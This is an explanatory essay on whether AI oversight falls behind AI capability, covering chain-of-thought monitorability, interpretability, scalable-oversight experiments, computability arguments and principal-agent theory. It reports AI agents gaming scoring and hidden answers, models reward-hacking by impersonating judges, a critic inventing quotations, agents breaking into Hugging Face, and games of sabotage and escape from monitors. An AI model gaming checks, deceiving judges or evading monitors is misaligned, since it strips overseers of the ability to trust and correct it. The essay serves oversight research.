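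The clearest figures come from mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and skill at silent mathematics may not carry over to other work. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

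Other companies' models show the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One cause is hard to avoid because it comes from the first step in building a model, which is training it to predict text. Developers measure success at this step by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without written reasoning. If so, the most basic way of improving a model also makes its written reasoning less necessary.

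The design of the network matters too. The same post cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more computation between written words. Another cause, according to Pachocki, is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

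Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The reward is based on mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H(output) is how uncertain someone is about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(output | reasoning) is how uncertain they are afterward. The larger the difference, the more they have learned from the reasoning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to write reasoning that satisfies one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, and it helped in every case. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

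This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable. But reasoning that predicts an output well is not necessarily the reasoning that produced it. A model could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, then write an informative explanation that reaches the same answer a different way. Tests on three models also can't show whether the method will still work on systems that need written reasoning less and less.

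The gap is growing for visible reasoning, but how much this matters depends on the task. If a model solves a mathematics problem without showing its reasoning, an overseer can still check the answer. But when an agent spends hours changing a company's computer systems, the overseer may need to know what a change is for before it takes effect, and the agent's reasoning is often the best place to find out.

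### Predicting what a model will do

An overseer who can't follow a model's reasons might still be able to predict its behaviour, as Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would usually win. Pachocki is not very confident that overseers can do this. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and their results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

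The main difficulty is generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations it has not met before. Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of it and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. One of the essay's examples is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' training carried over only partly to that situation. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

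AI abilities are also usually more uneven than human abilities. Someone who does very well in a law exam can probably also read a contract, but a model's score on one task is a weaker guide to its ability at the next. Current training improves easily measured skills fastest, so tests may be misleading about other skills. Pachocki thinks it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a system is as it overtakes people in more areas.

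OpenAI's admission is testimony rather than measurement, but it carries some weight because the company has little to gain from making it. Better evidence would be a public record comparing developers' forecasts before each training run with the results. If the errors grew from one generation of models to the next, that would directly support the premise that AI is outrunning its overseers' understanding.

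### Science beyond human understanding

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) worry that AI will make discoveries too advanced for people to understand. They call this "transcendent knowledge", define it as impossible for humans to verify and control, and compare the systems that would produce it to oracles or prophets.

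They expect this from fully autonomous AI researchers that choose their own questions and run their own experiments. They consider today's agents an earlier stage because people still supervise them. They see two dangers in full autonomy. A system might act against human interests without anyone being able to tell from its work. Or it might be perfectly safe but make human scientists obsolete, leaving nobody to notice a new ethical problem or blow the whistle.

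They propose keeping AI from becoming fully autonomous and keeping its science understandable to humans. They acknowledge that this could mean giving up new medicines or sources of energy, and that companies and governments might ignore the limits.

The definition conflates being unable to understand a result with being unable to verify it. Resnik and colleagues mention AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for engineers to understand, but engineers can still measure whether a chip works. Mathematicians can likewise have a computer check a proof before anyone has fully understood it.

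Some of their other examples are not hard to understand. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed the answer that the team had already confirmed in the laboratory but had not yet published, so the researchers had no trouble understanding it.

One example they imagine for a different purpose is more worrying. An AI system studies how much weight a roof can bear but leaves out heavy snow, and the roof collapses and kills 50 people. An engineer who could follow the study might notice the omission, but one who could only confirm that the calculations were correct would probably approve it. As AI does more of this kind of work, the comprehension gap could grow even without transcendent discoveries. There is little evidence so far about how often this happens.

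A narrower worry is that only a few people inside the companies will still understand AI and its work. Resnik and colleagues note that private firms develop much of today's autonomous AI and often avoid transparency by claiming proprietary rights. Outsiders who study visible reasoning already face this problem. They learned about GPT-6 Astra's reported design from the press. draganover is asking every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

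Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold information about their models from outsiders. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, partly to keep others from using it to train copies of the model. According to Pachocki, the more important reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. Hiding the reasoning from the public kept it informative for OpenAI's own staff. A regulator who could see only what the public sees would have a wider comprehension gap than OpenAI does, and could close part of it by getting access to the reasoning.

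### Whether AI has to be opaque

Most people have never understood most technology, and they leave it to specialists. Specialists can't fully explain AI either, but that is not new. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years, relying on experience and trials, before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

People can use something safely without understanding its mechanism, as they did with aspirin for years. But aspirin stayed the same throughout, while developers replace their AI models every few months, which leaves less time to learn from experience. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Testing is a weaker substitute for understanding when a model may behave differently afterwards.

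Another objection, made in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025), is that AI is opaque only because of how people have chosen to build it. Neural networks have many more adjustable numbers than they need to represent what they learn, because the extra ones help training escape from dead ends. The networks also have little modular structure, so nobody can understand them one part at a time, the way a mechanic can understand a car's brakes without knowing much about its engine.

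Erden's alternative draws on developmental biology. In an experiment on fruit flies, a small change in where a single gene was active caused eye-like structures to grow on the wings. The change switched on an existing developmental programme in a new place, so the flies did not have to evolve a new eye. Erden proposes that AI should learn in a similar way, by keeping each skill as a stable module, adjusting higher-level controls that determine when to use it, and growing new parts only where it needs them. People could then examine the system one part or level at a time.

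Erden cites promising early work, but the leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's history helps explain why. The company concentrated on a few methods that kept improving with more computing power because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. A developer that switched to a clearer but less proven design would risk falling behind.

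Even among neural networks, design can affect how easy a system is to understand. Cammarata writes that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Engineers later changed the design of such networks to help their deeper layers learn. With the same model size and training data, the changes also happened to make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Looped transformers, another design choice, seem to make reasoning less visible. Developers therefore have some influence over how opaque their systems are, but the first premise will still hold if they choose designs mainly to make the systems more capable.

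### Whether better tools can close the gap

Cammarata goes well beyond one old image model, with the working hypothesis that researchers were wrong to blame superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises some of Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased a model's error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any one moment. Automated descriptions of neurons could also predict when those neurons would be active.

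If this holds up, it is very good for interpretability. But testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on the companies' own models, whose designs are secret. Understanding each neuron is only a start, because a model's behaviour depends on interactions among many neurons. Researchers also test their descriptions on the texts they have, but overseers worry most about situations that nobody has tried.

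Anthropic's tools are improving too. Its Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its work. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model that reasons in steps should represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin". The lens relies on an average over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into groups and largely discards the ones that give poor readings. It finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

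Both comparisons are with an older tool or an older model. Nobody has measured whether researchers can explain more of the newest model in 2026 than they could of the newest model in 2025. The evidence therefore shows a large gap in understanding of models' inner workings, but not whether that gap is growing.

Models write down less of what they do than they did a year ago, so interpretability tools have to supply information that overseers used to get by reading. AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Until the tools are reliable enough to fill that gap, the first premise is probably true of the leading models, mainly because their visible reasoning, which had been the easiest way to follow them, is becoming less informative.

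## How well a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

An overseer who understands less of what an AI system does may still catch its mistakes, just as a reader who could never have written a novel can notice that a character's eyes change colour. The second premise of the drift argument is that overseers catch fewer mistakes as the systems get further ahead of them. This is hard to test directly because an experimenter needs to know the right answers to grade an overseer's verdicts, and in the case that worries people most, nobody knows them. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers, usually with a weaker AI model standing in for the human overseer. Most of this work aims at scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems.

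### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between two players. A "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard", which is usually the less capable of the two. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind chess players use, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is lower by some gap, its chance of winning is

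P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The Guard wins 50 per cent of the time with no gap, 36 per cent at a gap of 100 points, 24 per cent at 200 and 9 per cent at 400. These figures illustrate the shape of the curve and are not forecasts of real oversight. The formula assumes that a lower-rated player wins less often, so it cannot support that premise.

Experiments, unlike the formula, can show whether a lead in general ability turns into a lead at escaping oversight. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then had the models play several oversight games against each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

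They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, then level off. A counting game shows why it levels off. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who goes first and says 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 will beat any opponent, however clever. On a task like this, a competent overseer does no worse when the system it oversees becomes more capable.

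The four oversight games were less tidy.

| Game | The Guard's task | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
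| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improved, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improved, escapers hardly changed | 9.4% |

The rate for debate looks by far the best, but a judge could get 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The other three rates look very low, though Engels and colleagues estimated them by extending straight lines through the ratings. In the actual Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest saboteurs got past the weakest inspectors only about half the time.

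The low rates also support the premise less than they seem to. If more capable escapers did hardly any better at Wargames, a wide gap in ability can't be the main reason Guards lose, and the game must favour the escaper at most levels of ability. Backdoor Code is the only game where attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did. Even there, stronger models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding them.

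However, the Houdinis schemed only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but couldn't because many of the models were proprietary. A system that had practised deceiving its overseers, or had its own reason to deceive them, might do considerably better.

### Chains of overseers

One way to handle a wide gap in capability between overseer and system is to check in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances for each check.

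Whether a chain of checks helps depends on the task. Suppose first that a Guard and Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two checks of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, so the chain does worse than the single check.

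If the task favours overseers, so that a Guard starts 400 points ahead of an equally capable Houdini, a single check across a 400-point gap is an even contest. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time, so both win 58 per cent of the time. A third step lowers the overall rate to 56 per cent. Engels and colleagues also found, over a wide range of cases, that chaining helps most where overseers already have the advantage and does not help elsewhere. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps, so chaining cannot improve on them.

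The calculation treats the checks as independent, which is optimistic because if the first overseer approves a model with a hidden flaw, that model becomes the next overseer.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how long control would last if people had to repeat the exercise at regular intervals and a single failure would end control permanently. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p) rounds. With a 1 per cent risk every month, that is 69 months, or a little under six years. Most failures of oversight so far have been repairable, and for those the formula greatly underestimates how long control would last.

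### A student better than its teacher

An overseer also shapes a system by training it, and training may tolerate a poor teacher better than checking tolerates a poor inspector. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, for comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

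PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the student 70 per cent, and the copy trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct answers. Encouraging it to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much about the task from its training text, so the teacher only has to draw out that ability. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products. The research group EleutherAI later tried several improvements, but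 only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

The best result since then came from AI agents doing the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how two people at Anthropic spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

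The 0.97 result is limited evidence that a weak teacher's mistakes hardly matter, because both models were small (0.5 billion and 4 billion weights) and the agents could tune their methods to the test by submitting answers for scoring as often as they liked. The winning method carried over to mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

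The project was also an unplanned test of oversight, and the overseers did not do very well. Some agents worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers did eventually notice the tricks, and they found the agents' honest ideas much quicker to verify than to invent. They expect this to change if people keep rewarding AI researchers only for results.

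Weak-to-strong training has a more basic limitation as a reply to the second premise. Researchers can compute a PGR only because they have the correct answers. An overseer without them could not tell whether it had trained an excellent student or a bad one. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may be very good at predicting human judgements. Such a model could learn to give the answer its overseer would approve, even when that answer is wrong. In these experiments, the small models' mistakes were not deliberate, and the large models had no incentive to exploit them.

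### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help the overseer directly. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder for one system to defend than for the other to expose. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, because they could quote the relevant passages, but it often made little difference when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

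Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judges accepted bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the proposer.

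In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through an input that supposedly broke the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge only summarised the disagreement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result casts some doubt on the second premise, because a critic is useful to a judge precisely when it is the more capable of the two.

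A harder test is to train the debaters to win, since training can reward them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A Gemini model earned rewards for solutions that a weaker Gemini model accepted. Trained on its own, it soon learned to get the judge's approval instead of the right answer, which researchers call reward hacking, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or a critic.

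Adding a critic that earned rewards when the judge rejected the solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the lowest and highest figures. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because someone training a model without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

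Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. As the second premise predicts, the models learned to fool it faster. But letting the proposer reply to the critic brought accuracy back almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique.

Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length. Facing the weakened judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them, but the length limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

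Adding more judges does not necessarily make checking more reliable. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model that learned to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, though the model became no more accurate. It also got better at fooling a separate judge that had played no part in training. When the judge wrote down its own answer before assessing the model's, it wrongly accepted only about 1 per cent. But this method requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, which an overseer much weaker than the system cannot do.

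People are the most important overseers here, but there is less evidence about them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Advice from a single AI, which might argue for either side, did not help. A weighted vote among several judges after a debate was the most accurate, at 65 per cent.

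Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have got half right. The improvement is more impressive because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, but people who are still wrong four times in ten are a weak safeguard. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, both of which had known about 85 per cent of the answers at the start.

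Human judges are also open to manipulation. In the experiments reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges sided with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. The 13 judges who mentioned a bias in their explanations chose that debater about as often as the others. Judges who looked for inconsistencies chose that debater in only two of eight cases, which is encouraging, but eight cases are far too few to base a training course on.

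None of this tests a debater whose own goals favor misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues did instruct some models to mislead the judge, but training largely overrode the instruction for the model proposing solutions, because getting the answer right was an easier way to win. A goal the model had learned earlier might be harder to override, and they left that for later work. Debate also relies on the systems competing, and Engels and colleagues point out that two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, with one making a convincing argument and the other a deliberately weak objection.

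### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers argue that no experiment could show that oversight of a sufficiently capable system can work, because perfect checking is mathematically impossible. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

Their proof starts by assuming that there is a perfect harm-checker, which always finishes and correctly answers whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T that has no contact with the outside world, one can write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so the harm-checker's answer also reveals whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program, which is known as the halting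 problem, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as input. Checking the machine would then require checking every program, which is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on every program, whereas an overseer has a particular system to check. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is plainly safe, and engineers have proved useful properties of much larger programs, including an operating system. CSER adds that developers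 could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no one can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But engineers can combine a finite set of parts with proven properties into infinitely many systems that share those properties, provided that each system always halts. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated something like this and thought such restricted programs would be useless against problems as big as epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

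The theorem also sets a stricter standard for control than an overseer needs. It counts a control strategy as successful only if it stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious overseer could refuse every program it could not confirm was safe, and accept that this would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that people might make very small but never zero. Nuclear reactors and aircraft also have error rates above zero.

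The theorem is also irrelevant to the second premise, because it doesn't involve a capability gap. An overseer far more capable than the system would be just as unable to check every possible program, so the result can't show that checking gets worse as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. CSER says that real AI systems may still be very hard to predict, but this would be because of their complexity, not the halting problem.

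### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. In the newsletter Import AI's retelling, the staff mean well but can't put everything on hold until the boss wakes up, so they find ways to make decisions without the boss. The chief executive eventually controls very little, even though nobody set out to take over.

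Aguirre uses the analogy to argue that control over superintelligence would be impossible or meaningless even if the system had good aims, because people could not keep up with its speed or the complexity and depth of its thinking. If it had bad aims, people would also have to compete with a faster and better strategist. The analogy improves on the computability argument because it gives a reason for oversight to get worse as the gap grows. The chief executive could still read a summary of each week's work if the system ran at ten times human speed, but at a thousand times, even the summary would be too long to read without condensing it further.

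Still, many organisations have overseers who are much slower than the people they oversee. A company's board may meet only a few times a year, so it employs auditors who work at the company's speed and insists that certain decisions wait for the next meeting. People could do both with AI, using other AI systems as the auditors. The analogy is therefore a strong argument against supervising every step, but a weaker one against controlling the few decisions that can wait. Its force depends on how many important decisions can wait and whether the auditors are trustworthy.

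Aguirre's standard for control is also very demanding. It requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A system that nobody understands is therefore out of control by definition, even if people can do the other four things. This assumes an answer to the question in the drift argument's third premise. Aguirre accepts that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers formally verified their systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but objects that this would require developers to reverse almost all their present priorities.

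### Whether help can keep pace with the gap

A growing gap in ability weakens an overseer who works alone, at least on tasks where extra ability helps the system being checked. The experiments do not show that it must weaken an overseer who also gets better help. Each advance that makes an AI system harder to check also makes a better critic available. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models both wrote answers that were harder to criticise and were better at criticism.

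Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the overseer can check the critic's objections. If a critic says that a certain input will crash a program, a programmer can test it by running the program. If two AI systems disagree about whether a new financial product will cause a crisis in ten years, a regulator has no such test and may choose the one that sounds more confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate did help people with scientific claims outside their expertise, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found gains for AI judges on mathematics, code and logic problems, whose answers a computer can check. Each judge also belonged to the same family of models as the system it was judging. The gap between a person and a much more capable AI may cause different kinds of failure.

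So the second premise is too strong as a general rule. It is probably right about overseers who get no better help, and about judgements that nobody can break down into checkable claims. In other cases, help has sometimes made up for the modest gaps in ability that researchers have tried, but the helpers had no lasting reason to mislead anyone. The experiments have not tested whether help would still be enough if the helpers had such a reason, and this is the most important question they leave open.

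## Whether people can control what they do not understand

People control many things they do not understand. A patient with appendicitis can get good surgery without knowing how to operate, shareholders hire managers to run companies they could not run themselves, and regulators approve drugs when nobody knows how they work. If these people really are in control, a comprehension gap may do little harm, and the third premise of the drift argument, that nothing fully replaces understanding, is doubtful.

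### Doctors, managers and drugs

A surgical patient's main protection is other doctors, who understand surgery even if the patient doesn't. They train and examine surgeons, see how surgeons' patients do, and can give a second opinion or testify in court. An AI system that nobody understands has no such experts to check it. The nearest equivalent is other AI systems, which have helped weaker judges in experiments but may miss the same problems it does, especially if they are copies of the same model.

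Shareholders can judge a manager by the company's profits. They can dismiss the manager if profits are poor for long enough, and in the meantime they can pay the manager partly in shares. These methods work badly when losses take years to appear or when the manager can make the accounts look better than they should. They also depend on knowing roughly what managers want, which is fairly easy because nearly all people prefer more money to less and freedom to prison. Developers know much less about what training has led an AI system to pursue.

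Drugs are the closest comparison, because sometimes no expert can explain how they work, as with aspirin before 1971. In a trial, researchers give the drug to some patients at random and a dummy pill to the rest, then count how many in each group recover. The number of patients limits what they can learn. If n patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that the side effect's true rate is below 3/n. If none of 3,000 patients has it, they can rule out a rate much above one in a thousand, but not a rate of one in a hundred thousand.

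A popular AI model can handle 3,000 cases very quickly, so it can soon have a far longer track record than any drug. But the rule only works if later cases resemble earlier ones, which may not be true for models that can detect when they are being tested. Handling a million refunds correctly is also poor evidence of how a model would behave when first put in charge of a power grid.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. The program seemed very accurate in the company's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly picking up cases that doctors had already noticed. Someone who understood where the predictions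 came from could have seen this before any hospital bought the program, but without that understanding, people found out from its failures.

Regulators can use penalties to control AI they do not understand, but somebody still has to understand the harm it causes. The driverless car company Cruise lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of the reason it fell behind its rival Waymo, which was more cautious about safety. Regulators could punish Cruise without being able to explain its cars' neural networks, because a crash is easy to see and to trace to a car. Social media companies have faced much less pressure over their recommendation algorithms, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is partly because it is hard to show that an algorithm caused a given harm.

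### What economists know about delegation

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows things the principal doesn't and also wants something different.

A simple example shows how a principal can cope. Suppose an employee could gain g by cheating, the employer catches cheats with probability p, and an employee who loses the job loses something worth w compared with the next best job. Honesty pays if

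p × w ≥ g, or equivalently w ≥ g / p

If cheating is worth £100 and the employer catches half of all cheats, the job has to be worth at least £200 more than the alternative to deter cheating. If the employer understands the work less well and catches only one cheat in ten, the job has to be worth at least £1,000 more. Economists call this extra value an agency rent. The employer in this example can stay in control despite a comprehension gap, but must pay more as the gap widens. No amount is enough if the employer never catches anyone or has nothing to take away.

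The economist Robin Hanson used this body of theory to argue against fears of an AI catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson considered Paul Christiano's scenario, in which influence-seeking AI systems become so entrenched that people cannot recover if many of them fail at once. Hanson argued that the scenario did not fit what economists know about failures of delegation, and thought that anyone who believed AI was radically different from other agents should have to show why.

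Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that existing theory gives little support to either side. Christiano told them that the scenario requires only that AI systems collect ordinary agency rents for years and then use the influence they have built up. Principal-agent models estimate the size of these rents, not what the agent does with them. For example, if an employee spends their wages on a gun and shoots their employer, the employer is much worse off, but the agency rent is no higher.

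Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In an example Carlier and Davidson take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A principal can't write a contract against an action they haven't thought of. Hanson replied that ordinary employment is full of things employers haven't thought of, so either AI is unusual in this respect or economists could usefully model this lack of foresight. His point is fair, but it doesn't help an overseer until somebody does the modelling.

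An even bigger gap in the theory is that it rarely considers agents who reason better than their principals, which is the case that overseers of AI need to know about. Economists mostly study capable firms dealing with individuals. After an extensive search, which included asking specialists in contract theory, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Some results may still carry over. Rents tend to rise with task complexity and fall with competition between agents, which could be fierce among AI systems because they are easy to copy.

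Hanson's argument also requires someone to enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that the argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson thought people would promptly stop using AI if they could not enforce agreements with it. One of their readers doubted, with some reason, that people would stop so quickly, since they would first have to notice that they could not enforce the agreements.

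It is also unclear what an AI system has to lose. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace a wage. Another reader pointed out that people don't need to pay an AI system if they can set its motives directly. That would put developers in a much better position than any employer, but they would need to know which motives their training had produced. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more hopeful about the economics and argues that economists had already defined several kinds of AI scheming under other names. Even so, a remedy that relies on punishment will fail if nobody can detect the cheating or punish it.

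### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is a cleaner test because people can sometimes be sure that a result is correct before they understand it. They use a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics.

Someone first writes the claim in Lean, with an exact definition of every term. A person or an AI system then writes the proof in the same language. Finally, a fairly small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

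The checker doesn't look for proofs or judge whether an argument is plausible. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but the author's intelligence doesn't affect the result, and neither does persuasive writing, which fooled the judges in some debate experiments. Experts can examine the core program once and then rely on it for every proof. If they suspect a bug, they can run the proof through an independently written checker.

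In September 2026 this method passed a demanding test. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and proved that it could. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that Astra is significantly less capable than the internal model that found the proof. Anyone can now run the check without trusting OpenAI or either model.

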